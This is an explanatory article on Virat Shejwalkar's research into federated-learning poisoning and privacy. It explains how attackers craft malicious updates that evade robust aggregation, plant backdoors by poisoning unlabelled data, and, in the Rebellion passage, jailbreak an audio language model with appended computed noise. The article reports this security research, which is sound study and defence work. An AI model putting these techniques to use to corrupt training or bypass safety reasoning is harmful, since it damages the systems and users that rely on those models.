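# Virat Shejwalkar: research on poisoning and privacy in machine learning, from UMass Amherst to Google

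## Career, collaborators and the basics of federated learning

Virat Shejwalkar is a computer scientist who works on the security and privacy of machine learning. Shejwalkar received a doctorate from the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2023 and then joined Google. Most of the doctoral research was on federated learning, in which many participants train one shared model. Each participant keeps its own data and sends a central server only updates to the model. For example, Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, learns to predict the next word from updates sent by users' phones, while the text they type stays on the phones.

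A server that never sees the data cannot easily check whether a participant's update is honest. Security researchers call the deliberate corruption of training "poisoning", and by 2021 they had published many attacks and defences. Shejwalkar's best-known paper, *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), argued that this research assumed attackers far stronger than those real systems face. Its co-authors were Amir Houmansadr, Shejwalkar's doctoral adviser, and Peter Kairouz and Daniel Ramage of Google. The paper appeared in 2022 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the leading conferences in computer security.

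### From chip security to machine learning

Shejwalkar trained as an electrical engineer. A CV from late 2022 lists a combined bachelor's and master's degree at the Indian Institute of Technology, Bombay, from 2010 to 2015. The thesis, under Virendra Singh, was about side-channel attacks, in which an attacker recovers a secret from the way a device runs instead of breaking the cipher mathematically. It focused on scan circuitry, which lets engineers read a chip's internal state for testing but can also expose that state to an attacker. On a student home page, Shejwalkar (2020) described the result as countermeasures for hardware that runs AES, the standard cipher for most encrypted data.

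Shejwalkar then worked as a software engineer at the chip maker Qualcomm in Hyderabad from July 2015 to December 2016, on the part of the 3G phone standard that controls radio connections. From March to August 2017, Shejwalkar held a research post under the cryptographer Alex Biryukov in the CryptoLux group at the University of Luxembourg. The post involved work on FELICS, a tool for comparing the performance of lightweight ciphers, which suit devices with little memory or power.

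Shejwalkar began a doctorate at UMass Amherst in September 2017 and published a first conference paper, on location privacy, in 2019. By 2020, Shejwalkar's home page listed two lines of work: the poisoning of federated learning, and attacks that infer private information from trained models. Nearly all of Shejwalkar's research since then has been in one of these two areas.

### The doctoral years and the people in them

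Houmansadr has been Shejwalkar's most regular collaborator. In January 2026, dblp, a public computer science bibliography, listed twelve conference papers and three journal articles by Shejwalkar, and Houmansadr co-wrote eleven of the fifteen. The two have continued to publish together since Shejwalkar left Amherst.

Shejwalkar's first work on defending federated learning came out of a visit to Reza Shokri at the National University of Singapore from May to August 2018. It led to Cronus, a scheme in which participants exchange their models' predictions instead of the models' parameters, so each message is much smaller and gives an attacker fewer values to manipulate.

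In the summer of 2021, Shejwalkar interned at Microsoft Research, working with Robert Sim and Huseyin Inan to measure how much private information text-classification models leak. From September to December of that year, Shejwalkar did a first internship at Google, on a topic outside poisoning and privacy. With Candice Schumann and Hao Wu, Shejwalkar studied whether training a small object-detection model to imitate a larger one makes it less fair.

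The paper with Kairouz and Ramage was already public in August 2021, so it did not come from either internship. Ramage had also co-written *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), the Google paper that gave federated learning its name. Kairouz was also at Google, so half of the 2021 paper's authors came from a company that uses federated learning in its own products. They were well placed to know what a real deployment looks like, but their employer also had an interest in such deployments being found safe. That is a reason to examine the paper's evidence closely, though not to dismiss it.

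A second Google internship, which began in June 2022, set the direction of Shejwalkar's later career. Om Thakkar and Abhradeep Guha Thakurta brought Shejwalkar into work on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the outcome of a computation. Training under such a limit usually means adding noise, which lowers accuracy, and Shejwalkar's task was to recover some of that accuracy. The main product of the internship was a method that reuses copies of the model saved during training, which Shejwalkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2022) describe in *Recycling Scraps*.

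Shejwalkar expected to graduate in December 2022, according to the CV, but the dissertation, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning*, is dated September 2023. Houmansadr chaired the committee, whose other members were Mohit Iyyer, Daniel Sheldon and Prateek Mittal. Mittal had already co-written three papers with Shejwalkar on protecting the privacy of training data.

### The post at Google

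Affiliation lines on papers from 2025 establish Shejwalkar's move to Google. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a February survey of defences in federated learning (FL), lists Shejwalkar at Google in San Jose. *Recycling Scraps* (Shejwalkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the internship project, gives the more specific "Google Deepmind", Google's AI laboratory. *Rebellion* (Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), from November, again lists "Google".

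*Rebellion* also shifts the subject from federated training to the safety of models that take speech as input. It concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio-7B, an openly available model that takes spoken questions and answers in text, to reason about safety before replying. After ordinary training of this kind, the model gave no harmful answers to plainly spoken dangerous questions. When an attacker appended about three seconds of specially computed noise, 26.25% of its answers were harmful.

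The proposed remedy is to train the model while disturbing its internal state in the direction that most damages its safety reasoning. That cut the harmful share to 1.25%. The defence was weaker against longer noise. At twelve seconds the harmful share was 32.5%, compared with 90% for ordinary training. The attacker needs the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, to compute the noise. Anyone can download those for Qwen2-Audio, but an outsider would not have them for a model that a company keeps on its own servers. How much an attacker can plausibly know and do is also a recurring issue in Shejwalkar's work on federated learning.

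### One round of training

Researchers call the participants in federated learning clients. In Gboard, the clients are phones. Training proceeds in rounds, and Khan and colleagues describe a round in terms that fit most systems.

The server first selects *n* clients out of the *N* that take part, and sends each of them the current model. The model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. Each selected phone, say phone *k*, then trains its copy on the text that its own user has typed. Training nudges the parameters so that the model's guesses come closer to the words the user chose, and the phone ends up with a slightly different list, θₖ. It does not send the text. It sends its update, the difference between the two lists:

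Δₖ = θₖ − θ

The server combines the updates with an aggregation rule. The simplest rule is the average, and with it the new model is

θ(new) = θ + η × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / *n*

where η, the server's learning rate, sets how far the model moves in one round. The server then selects another group of phones and repeats the procedure.

This version, federated averaging, lets a phone train on its data several times before sending an update to the server. In an older alternative, each client computes a single correction from a small sample of its data and sends it immediately, so training takes many more rounds to reach the same quality. The number of rounds matters because communication is the scarce resource. In tests on five kinds of model and four datasets, McMahan and colleagues found that federated averaging needed between a tenth and a hundredth as many rounds.

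A single phone can distort a plain average. If 99 phones report that a parameter should rise by 1 and the hundredth reports that it should fall by 1,000, the average is −9.01, and the parameter moves the wrong way. Robust aggregation rules are designed to remove or weaken such updates. The trimmed mean, for example, discards the highest and lowest values reported for each parameter, which here would include the −1,000, and averages the rest. An attacker who knows that the server uses a trimmed mean will therefore send a less conspicuous update, and much of the research on poisoning is about how much damage such updates can do.

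### What a poisoner wants, and how

Some attackers use untargeted poisoning, which makes the model worse on every kind of input. Gboard's suggestions, for example, would get worse for everyone. Others plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the model misbehave only on inputs with a chosen feature. A keyboard model with a backdoor might work normally until a user typed a particular company's name, and then suggest an insult.

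The feature that triggers a backdoor can occur naturally or be added by the attacker. Shejwalkar gives examples from image recognition, the subject of most of the experiments. A model might misclassify cars photographed against a striped background, or any picture to which the attacker has added a small letter "F". The dissertation also distinguishes attacks on a few specific inputs that share no common feature, such as ten particular photographs.

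Shejwalkar chose to concentrate on untargeted poisoning, partly for practical reasons. It can harm a large share of a system's users and go unnoticed for a long time, and most published defences claim to stop it, so studying it can test those claims. Khan and colleagues go further and call backdoors much weaker than untargeted attacks because they affect only some inputs. They are right if strength is measured by accuracy lost across all inputs, but that measure is a poor guide to harm. As the dissertation notes, some backdoors could give an intruder unauthorised access to an application.

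The other way to classify attacks is by method, which depends on how much access the attacker has to a compromised client (one that the attacker controls or whose data the attacker can alter). In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the data. For example, someone could type misleading sentences into a phone for weeks, and Gboard would then compute an update from them in the normal way. The attacker needs no technical access to the training software, but has only indirect influence over what the phone sends.

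In model poisoning, the attacker takes control of the client and rewrites the update directly. The −1,000 in the example above is such an update, since ordinary typing would be unlikely to produce it. Shejwalkar points out that this attack is hard because the attacker must understand and break through the security of the device that runs the application, but an attacker who succeeds can interfere in every round for which the server selects that device. To control many devices, an attacker has to repeat the break-in or find a flaw that works on all of them.

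### Phones and hospitals

Federated learning uses the same procedure in two quite different settings. Gboard belongs to the cross-device setting, where the clients are phones, watches and other small devices. Khan and colleagues put the number of clients at a few thousand to billions, of which the server selects a tiny fraction in each round. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations, such as banks that jointly train a model of credit risk or hospitals that pool what they know about a disease. There are at most about a hundred clients, and all take part in every round.

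A compromised client's usefulness to an attacker depends on the setting. A hospital contributes to every round of training, so an attacker who controls it can push the model in the same direction each time. A single phone rarely takes part. If a server picked 1,000 phones at random from 100 million, any given phone would have a one in 100,000 chance of being included in that round.

Studies of poisoning usually state the attacker's strength as a percentage of the clients, so the number of clients the attacker controls depends on how many there are in total. Khan and colleagues, in line with earlier work, set the percentage at 20% for most of their experiments, which would be ten of 50 hospitals or 20 million of 100 million phones.

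## Doctoral work on poisoning attacks and defences

Most of Shejwalkar's doctoral experiments also gave the attacker control of 20% of the clients. In a 2022 study with Google, Shejwalkar rejected that share as unrealistic, but it suited the earlier experiments, which were meant to test whether robust aggregation rules gave the protection their designers had promised against attackers of about this strength.

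Shejwalkar and Houmansadr reported the main test in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, a paper for the 2021 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). In computing, a "Byzantine" participant may behave in any way, including maliciously.

### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

A malicious update must differ from the honest ones to do harm, but resemble them enough to get past a robust aggregation rule. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2020) had already treated this as an optimisation problem in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, but their attack stopped at the first malicious update that the rule accepted. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr searched for the most harmful update the rule would accept.

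Suppose that *m* of the *n* clients in a round are compromised and all send the same update, M. The attacker starts from Δ̄, an average of honest updates. An attacker who cannot see what other clients send can estimate it from the compromised clients' own data. M is this average, shifted by an amount γ in some harmful direction *p*, such as the exact reverse of Δ̄:

M = Δ̄ + γ*p*

If A is the server's aggregation rule, the attacker wants the γ and *p* that maximise

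‖ Δ̄ − A(M, …, M, Δₘ₊₁, …, Δₙ) ‖

which is the distance between the honest average and what the server actually computes. A larger γ does more harm until the rule starts to discard M, and then the distance shrinks again. The best γ therefore lies near the limit of what the rule tolerates.

Most robust rules sort or select updates, so the usual calculus-based optimisation methods do not work on them. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr therefore fixed the direction *p* and optimised only γ. The choice of direction mattered a great deal. In one test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one direction lowered the model's accuracy by 24.1 percentage points and another raised it by 4.7 points.

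This attack requires knowing the server's rule, which a company could keep secret. Two other attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, don't require this and instead use a general test of whether M could pass for honest. In Min-Max, M's distance from any honest update may not exceed the largest distance between two honest updates. In Min-Sum, the sum of squared distances from M to all the honest updates may not exceed the largest such sum for any honest update. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe Min-Sum as stricter, so its malicious update stays closer to the honest average.

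### What the attacks did to existing defences

The main comparison used four datasets and seven robust rules. One of the datasets was CIFAR10, which has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, split here among 50 clients, ten of them compromised. The table gives the attack impact, the model's best accuracy without an attack minus its best accuracy under the attack, for attackers who could not see the honest updates. Krum keeps the single update closest to its neighbours, and Multi-Krum averages several such updates. The median takes the middle value for each parameter. "A Little Is Enough" is a 2019 attack that hides small amounts of noise in the honest average.

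| Aggregation rule | Accuracy without attack (%) | Fang and colleagues | Attack tailored to the rule | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 19.8 | 43.1 | 18.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 11.2 | 35.3 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 12.9 | 45.0 | 19.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 |
| Median | 65.5 | 12.6 | 39.1 | 19.7 | 34.1 | 39.5 |

The tailored attack on the trimmed mean reduced the model's accuracy to 22.7%, where guessing would score 10%. Keeping the aggregation rule secret did not help much, since Min-Max, which does not need to know it, still lowered accuracy by 38.7 points. Hiding the honest updates did not help much either, since an attacker who could see them lowered accuracy by less than one additional point against the trimmed mean. Min-Sum was more effective than Min-Max against Krum, which accepts only an update near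 the centre of the group, but Min-Max was more effective against the trimmed mean, where a larger shift pulls the average farther.

The damage depended heavily on the task. On MNIST, which is easy to learn, the tailored attack reduced accuracy under the median by only 4.1 points. The damage also fell when the server chose only ten of the 50 clients for each round. The attack's impact on the trimmed mean then dropped from 45.0 points to 9.8, because many rounds included few or no compromised clients. *PoisonedFL* (2024) also notes that attacks of this family coordinate the compromised clients within a round but not from one round to the next, so their effects may not accumulate.

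Min-Max and Min-Sum have since become standard tests. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes both in a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences.

### Divide-and-Conquer

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr concluded from their attacks that an update's distance from the others is a poor way to tell whether it is malicious. An update may have millions of coordinates, one for each parameter, and honest updates differ slightly in nearly all of them. These differences add up, so honest updates lie far apart and a malicious one can also be far from the rest without standing out. But the compromised clients all push in the same direction, and that does stand out. The second half of the 2021 paper presents a defence based on this, Divide-and-Conquer.

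The server first picks some coordinates at random, 10,000 in the experiments, because the next step would take too much memory and computation on whole updates. It subtracts the average from each shortened update and finds the direction in which the updates vary most, the top right singular vector. If a group of clients has shifted its updates strongly in one direction, this vector tends to point from the honest updates towards the malicious ones. The server then scores each update by the square of its displacement from the average along that direction, drops the updates with the highest scores and averages the rest. It can repeat the filtering with new random coordinates and keep only the updates that survive every pass, but the experiments used a single pass.

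The server has to decide how many updates to drop, so it needs an estimate of how many clients are compromised.

A theorem, adapted from earlier work on poisoned datasets, states when this kind of filtering works. It assumes that the honest updates all come from one probability distribution and the malicious updates from another, and that neither has a variance above σ² in any direction. If ε is the malicious share, below one half, the filter can separate the two groups when their means μ_B and μ_M satisfy

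‖μ_B − μ_M‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

"Separate" here means that a fraction smaller than ε of each group may still fall on the wrong side of the line. The means must be at least √30σ (about 5.5σ) apart for a malicious share of 20%, and about 24.5σ apart for a share of 1%. The theorem does not cover malicious updates that stay closer than this, but Shejwalkar and Houmansadr argue from their experiments that such updates do little harm.

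The CIFAR10 results support them. They designed a new attack against Divide-and-Conquer, assuming the attacker knew the method and every honest update but not which coordinates the server would pick. This attack lowered accuracy by 6.1 points, while the strongest attack on the best older aggregation rule lowered it by 36.8 points.

The defence failed on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each of 3,400 clients holds one person's writing. Because people write differently, honest updates do not share a common direction, which violates the theorem's first assumption. Min-Sum cut accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3% when the attacker knew the honest updates, but no attack reduced it by more than 12.7 percentage points when the attacker did not know them.

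To see the honest updates, an attacker would have to intercept what other people's phones send, and according to the paper, the strongest version of this attacker has limited practical significance. The failure still matters because clients in federated learning normally have differing data. An existing remedy called resampling, which mixes updates to make them more alike, made the problem worse. With resampling, Min-Max lowered accuracy by 79.1 points even when the attacker could not see the honest updates. Shejwalkar explains in the dissertation that resampling increases the number of malicious updates the server processes.

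### Replacing numbers with votes

The second defence in the dissertation limits what a client can send. In *FRL*, Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) argue that poisoning succeeds because clients can report any number for any parameter. In their method, federated rank learning, clients report only a ranking of the parameters.

It relies on the fact that a large neural network with random connection strengths usually contains a smaller network that performs well even if those strengths are never adjusted. Training can therefore consist of choosing which connections to keep. The server sends every client the same random network, and each client ranks the connections in each layer by how useful they are on its own data. The server converts the rankings into points, adds up the points for each connection and keeps the top-scoring half of the connections.

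Suppose a layer has six connections, numbered 0 to 5, and there are three clients. Each client gives 5 points to the connection it ranks highest, 4 to the next, and so on down to 0. If the totals are 2, 12, 3, 11, 8 and 9, the server keeps connections 1, 3 and 5. A malicious client can change any total by at most 5 points, whereas in ordinary federated averaging it could report a change of −1,000.

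Mozaffari and colleagues also derived a limit on how often the vote goes wrong. They simplified it to a yes-or-no vote on each connection, in which every compromised client votes against its own honest judgement. Let *p* be the chance that an honest client supports a good connection, and α the compromised share. The expected share of votes in favour is then *q* = *p* + α(1 − 2*p*), and the chance of losing the connection is at most

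½ × √(*np*(1 − *p*)) / (*n*(*q* − ½))

With 25 clients, a fifth of them compromised, and *p* = 0.9, the limit is 12.5%. At *p* = 0.6 it rises to about 82%, which is too high to guarantee much. The vote protects connections only where honest clients agree on them.

In tests on CIFAR10 with 1,000 clients, 20% of them compromised, rank learning had an accuracy of 69.5%, down from 85.3% without an attack. Accuracy was 20.5% with the trimmed mean and 25.6% with Multi-Krum, even though both rules were given the exact number of compromised clients. Because a ranking takes less space than a list of parameters, rank learning also cut communication by about 35%. The version for the 2023 USENIX Security conference, *Every Vote Counts* (Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2023), adds a test of backdoors. With 2% of clients compromised, a backdoor worked 82.7% of the time under federated averaging and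 49.2% of the time under rank learning.

The main comparison had a weakness, however, because it did not use the same attacks throughout. It tested the older rules against the optimised attacks of 2021, and rank learning against an attack in which the compromised clients submit an honest ranking in reverse. Rank learning's designers had reasoned that this attack must be the worst possible.

Reversing a whole ranking was not the most damaging attack possible. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* that most of the reversal has no effect on which connections make the top half. If a malicious fourth client joined the example above, it could not lift connection 0, with 2 points, into the top half, because even 5 more points would leave that connection behind 1, 3 and 5. But it could easily put connection 4 ahead of connection 5, since they are one point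 apart. The attack in the paper concentrates on connections close enough to the cut-off for the compromised clients to move them across it.

Gong and colleagues again used CIFAR10, 1,000 clients and a compromised share of 20%, and their attacker could not see the honest rankings. The clients in this test held similar data, which Gong and colleagues consider the hardest condition for an attacker. They report impact as a percentage of the original accuracy, which converts to a drop from 85.3% to about 73% for the reversed rankings and to about 24% for the new attack. Shejwalkar's own earlier attack, Min-Max, reduced accuracy to about 43% when adapted to rankings and given the honest updates, so it was also stronger than the reversed rankings, the supposed worst case.

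The new attack also remained strong with fewer compromised clients, still removing 64.5% of the original accuracy when 10% of clients were compromised. Gong and colleagues tried their own defence, which filters out clients whose choices overlap least with everyone else's. It barely weakened the attack, and it lowered accuracy by nearly ten points when there was no attack.

A group that includes several of the same researchers then showed that an attacker can also control the amount of damage. In *Beyond Denial-of-Service*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) used 20% of the clients to hold a rank-trained model at an accuracy the attacker chose, with an average error of 0.224%. Training appears to proceed normally but produces a less accurate model, so an operator may not suspect an attack. Limiting each client to one vote restricts what it can do, but much less than the 2021 tests suggested.

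### Shared predictions, personal models and unlabelled data

In Cronus, the scheme from Shejwalkar's 2018 visit to Singapore, each participant runs its own model on a common set of unlabelled examples and sends the server its predictions. The server combines them with a robust method, and the participants train on the result. For a task with ten classes, a prediction is ten numbers per example, however large the model is. Participants can also use models of different designs, which is impossible when the server averages their parameters. However, the scheme needs a suitable set of examples that everyone can share.

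The last experiments in the dissertation concern personalised federated learning, in which each client gets its own version of the model. Using Reddit data, Shejwalkar found that for many clients, a model trained only on their own data was more accurate than the single model shared by all clients. One remedy is for each client to train the shared model further on its own data. In another, called Ditto, each client trains a separate model that must stay close to the shared one.

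Personalisation greatly reduced the effect of backdoors that rely on unusual inputs, such as pictures of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not appear in CIFAR10. This is probably because further training on a client's own clean data overwrites some of what the attacker planted. Without personalisation, these backdoors worked very well against federated averaging, even with norm bounding. Personalisation helped less against untargeted poisoning. The personalised models performed well when few clients were compromised, but not when a large share were.

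Shejwalkar also studied backdoors outside federated learning. In *The Perils of Learning from Unlabeled Data*, a paper for the 2023 International Conference on Computer Vision, Shejwalkar, Lingjuan Lyu and Houmansadr examined semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Developers tend to collect the unlabelled examples cheaply and without inspecting them, so an attacker can add altered ones without falsifying any labels. By poisoning 0.2% of the unlabelled data, the researchers made models misclassify more than 80% of the test inputs that carried the backdoor's trigger. The attacker did not need to know which training method the developers used.

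## The 2022 study with Google: which poisoning threats are realistic

The attacks that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr published in 2021 did serious damage only if the attacker already controlled a fifth of the clients. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, written with Kairouz and Ramage, they concluded that almost nobody could control that large a share of the clients in a system like Gboard. They then tested attackers they considered realistic and found that most of them did little harm.

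The team made its claims more cautious in revision. In the first version's abstract, they wrote that earlier studies had reached "somewhat misleading conclusions" and that federated learning was highly robust "even without any defenses". In the version accepted for the symposium, they wrote only that the effect of poisoning on real systems was "not fully understood", and that federated learning was highly robust with "simple, low-cost defenses". The evidence supports the later claims much better than the earlier ones.

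### Eight kinds of attacker

The team classified untargeted attacks by three properties. The attacker uses either data poisoning or model poisoning, and either can or cannot see the model during training. The attack is either offline (set up once before training starts) or online (the attacker keeps adjusting it). The team rejected six of the eight possible combinations.

| Method | Sees the model? | Timing | The team's verdict |
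|---|---|---|---|
| Model poisoning | No | Offline | Impossible, since anyone who controls the client can read the model on it |
| Model poisoning | No | Online | Impossible for the same reason |
| Model poisoning | Yes | Offline | Wasteful, since the attacker could interfere repeatedly |
| Model poisoning | Yes | Online | Realistic |
| Data poisoning | No | Offline | Realistic |
| Data poisoning | No | Online | Impractical, since the attacker sees nothing to adapt to |
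| Data poisoning | Yes | Offline | Pointless, since seeing the model takes a break-in, which allows model poisoning |
| Data poisoning | Yes | Online | Pointless for the same reason |

One realistic attacker therefore plants bad data on phones before training and never sees the model. The other has broken into phones, reads the model whenever the server sends it to one of them, and rewrites the updates those phones send back. Unlike the strongest attackers in the 2021 tests, neither can see honest clients' data or updates.

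The case against adaptive data poisoning depends on phones making suggestions with one model while training another, so that an attacker learns nothing about the second by trying out the first. This is convincing within a single training run, but less convincing over several months if the trained model later replaces the one in use and the attacker can see the effect of the earlier poisoning.

### What compromised clients cost

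Earlier studies of attacks assumed that up to 25% of clients were compromised, and studies of defences assumed up to 50%. They typically simulated 50 to 100 clients, all taking part in every round. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million devices. *Back to the Drawing Board* proposes limits of 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which for Gboard would still be 1 million and 100,000 devices.

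The limit is lower for model poisoning because devices are hard to break into. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and remove their protections, rent access to phones that criminals have already hijacked, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade malware scanners and Android's own checks, and might have to pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. The team points out that people with such access could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach a double-digit share of clients, but would probably control the server too, which would make defences there useless.

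This is a strong argument against assuming 25%, since 250 million phones at $25 each would cost more than $6 billion. It is a weaker argument for 0.01% as an upper limit, since 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million before engineering costs, which a government or a large competitor could afford. The cost also depends on the number of phones, not their share of the total, so in a cross-device system with only 10,000 clients, an attacker could buy 1% of them for $2,500.

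The team took its limits from two earlier papers and from discussions at a 2020 Google workshop, not from counts of compromised devices. Kairouz was the lead author of one paper and Ramage co-wrote the other. People who run such systems are well placed to make these estimates, but outsiders cannot easily check them.

### Stronger attacks and a cheap defence

The team also designed new attacks for its two realistic attackers. The data poisoner gives examples the wrong labels. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, the simple version relabels class *y* as 9 − *y*, so the model is trained to classify pictures from class 2 as class 7. Another version trains a stand-in model and gives each example the label that is least likely according to that model. More mislabelled data produces larger and more harmful updates, so against most aggregation rules the attacker adds noisy copies of the examples.

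The model poisoner trains the model to increase its errors, then rescales the update to do as much harm as the aggregation rule allows. Plain averaging doesn't limit the size of an update, so the attacker can multiply it by a number such as 10²⁰.

Norm bounding removes that option. The server sets a maximum length τ, and replaces any longer update Δ with

Δ × τ / ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the update's length. If the limit is 5, an update of length 50 shrinks to a tenth of its size and keeps its direction. The server then averages all the updates without trying to work out which are malicious. Multi-Krum, by contrast, compares every pair of updates, which means about 12.5 million comparisons in a round with 5,000 clients. Norm bounding also cost nothing in accuracy when there was no attack. On CIFAR10 it matched plain averaging at 86.6%, while Krum reached only 46.9%.

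### Results on three datasets

Data from real deployments belongs to the companies that run them, so the team used public datasets. FEMNIST has samples from 3,400 writers, and the team divided each writer's samples into ten parts to make 34,000 clients. They split CIFAR10 among 1,000 clients, and Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, among 5,000. The table shows the model's accuracy under plain averaging, as given in the paper's introduction.

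| Dataset | Clients per round | No attack (%) | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients (%) | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 50 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR10 | 25 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 25 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The paper gives two inconsistent sets of accuracy losses for FEMNIST. In the introduction, data poisoning lowers accuracy by 2 points and model poisoning by 10. In the experiments section, data poisoning lowers it by about 5 points and model poisoning by about 2, from a starting accuracy of 82.3%. The accepted version still contains both sets. Shejwalkar's dissertation gives only the second, without saying what was wrong with the first.

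Even the smaller losses may not be negligible. In explaining why untargeted poisoning matters, the team argues that a fall in accuracy on FEMNIST from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant, because a competitor could exploit it. That is a fall of 3 to 7 points, so a loss of 5 points is within the range and a loss of 10 is well above it.

The smallest share of attackers, 0.01% of the clients, also comes to less than one client on two of the datasets. It is three or four clients on FEMNIST, but half a client on Purchase and a tenth of one on CIFAR10. In describing the experiments, the team does not explain how it simulated a fraction of a client.

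With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean as a defence, no attack within the proposed limits reduced accuracy by more than about one percentage point on any dataset. Losses generally stayed below one point even with 1% of clients compromised. With 10% compromised, norm bounding did about as well as the trimmed mean on CIFAR10 and better on FEMNIST. In a longer test, in which model poisoners controlled 0.1% of clients for 5,000 rounds, norm bounding lost up to 5 points, while Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost none.

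The team found that limiting how much data each client may train on is an even simpler protection against data poisoning. The data poisoner does not control the training software, so the software can enforce the limit. When the limit was 100 times the average client's data, data poisoning had a negligible effect on the robust rules.

For cross-silo training, the team simulated 50 organisations, each with many users, and let some of the users supply poisoned data. This had almost no effect, even under plain averaging, whether the malicious users were spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations. The team did not test model poisoning in this setting. They argued it was unlikely, because an attacker would have to stay inside a professionally maintained system for a long time, or a participant would have to break its contract and perhaps the law. This argument relies on a judgement about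 how banks and hospitals behave, which the experiments did not test.

### The chance of selecting an attacker

The team attributes the robustness of plain averaging to the way the server selects clients. When few clients are compromised, most rounds include none of them. If a share *M* of a large population is compromised and the server picks *n* clients at random, the chance of picking at least one compromised client is

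1 − (1 − *M*)ⁿ

| Clients per round | *M* = 0.01% | *M* = 0.1% | *M* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 99% | Almost 100% |

With a 0.5% chance per round, the server has about a 92% chance of selecting a compromised client at least once over the 500 rounds of the FEMNIST test, and the first selection comes after 200 rounds on average. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, the team observes that under plain averaging, learning stops as soon as the server selects one model poisoner. Earlier researchers had claimed that a single compromised client could prevent training from succeeding. The team calls this incorrect for real cross-device systems, but its own observation suggests that the claim holds once the server selects that client.

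The measure of attack impact can hide such a collapse because it uses the best accuracy the model reaches in any round. If a model reached 80% accuracy in round 150 and an attacker destroyed it in round 200, the attack would count as almost harmless. An operator could go back to the copy from round 150, but would need reliable test data to identify it, and the model could be destroyed again when training resumed.

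The tests also selected few clients per round, while the team says real systems may select up to 5,000. At that size, if 0.01% of clients are compromised, about two in five rounds include at least one of them, which leaves plain averaging little time to learn. In the team's own tests with 1% of clients compromised, larger rounds made model poisoning more effective against plain averaging but not against the robust rules.

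The difference is clear with norm bounding. If *m* of the *n* clients in a round are compromised, together they can contribute at most τ × *m*/*n* to the average. One attacker among 5,000 clients contributes at most τ/5,000, however large an update it tries to send. For a given τ, the limit depends on the share of clients that are compromised, which larger rounds do not increase on average. This is why the revised abstract, which refers to "simple, low-cost defenses", is better supported. However, the team also reports that deployed applications used only plain averaging at the time.

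These calculations do not show how accurate the final model will be. The team named that as an open problem and asked for proofs of how well existing defences work when the server selects only a small fraction of clients in each round.

### Fake clients and backdoors

The cost argument holds only if every compromised client is a real device. An attacker who could register fake clients in software would avoid most of the expense. The team assumes that the service provider prevents this, and says that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should fix its security checks before it deploys federated learning. As an example, they cite a news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019. The assumption is reasonable for Gboard, since Android has a service for checking that a device is genuine, but less safe for a small company that lets anyone join.

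The study also leaves out backdoors, which can succeed with far fewer compromised clients. The team cites an earlier attack in which a single compromised client made a model trained by plain averaging misclassify one chosen input every time. They also note that mislabelled data can plant a backdoor despite strong defences, although the same technique has no effect as an untargeted attack, even on an undefended system.

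An operator who watches only a model's overall accuracy might not notice a backdoor. In the test where 2% of clients planted a backdoor that usually worked under plain averaging, Shejwalkar's dissertation reports that accuracy on ordinary images rose from 80% to 84.4%. However, 2% is 20 times the proposed limit for data poisoning, so the test does not show how well the backdoor would work within the limits.

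### Later studies of how researchers test defences

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr later worked with Khan and colleagues on a survey of 50 papers about defences, which builds on earlier work about flawed evaluations. Only 24% of the papers tested a cross-device system. About 40% relied on simple attacks, such as random noise, that other researchers had already shown to be weak. About half gave all clients similar data, which makes malicious updates easier to spot.

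Around 30% used MNIST, on which poisoning has little effect. In Khan and colleagues' own test with 20% of clients compromised, the trimmed mean lost less than one point on MNIST and up to 50 on CIFAR10. A defence tested only on MNIST could therefore look effective even if it did almost nothing.

The survey also includes a test closer to Gboard's task than anything in the 2022 study. It used text from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask and answer questions, with each of 342,477 users as a client and 50 clients per round. An attack by 20% of the clients did substantial damage under plain averaging, but it had no effect when less than 2% were compromised. Khan and colleagues call this a stronger result than the one from 2022, when attacks had some effect even at 0.01%.

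The two results are hard to compare. The 2022 attackers sent updates of unlimited size, while Khan and colleagues used a 2020 attack designed to get past robust rules. Khan and colleagues' server also used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each step to the size of recent updates, which limits how far one very large update can move the model. Some of the robustness may come from Adam rather than from the small share of attackers. In most other experiments, Khan and colleagues still used the customary 20% share of attackers so that their results could be compared with earlier work.

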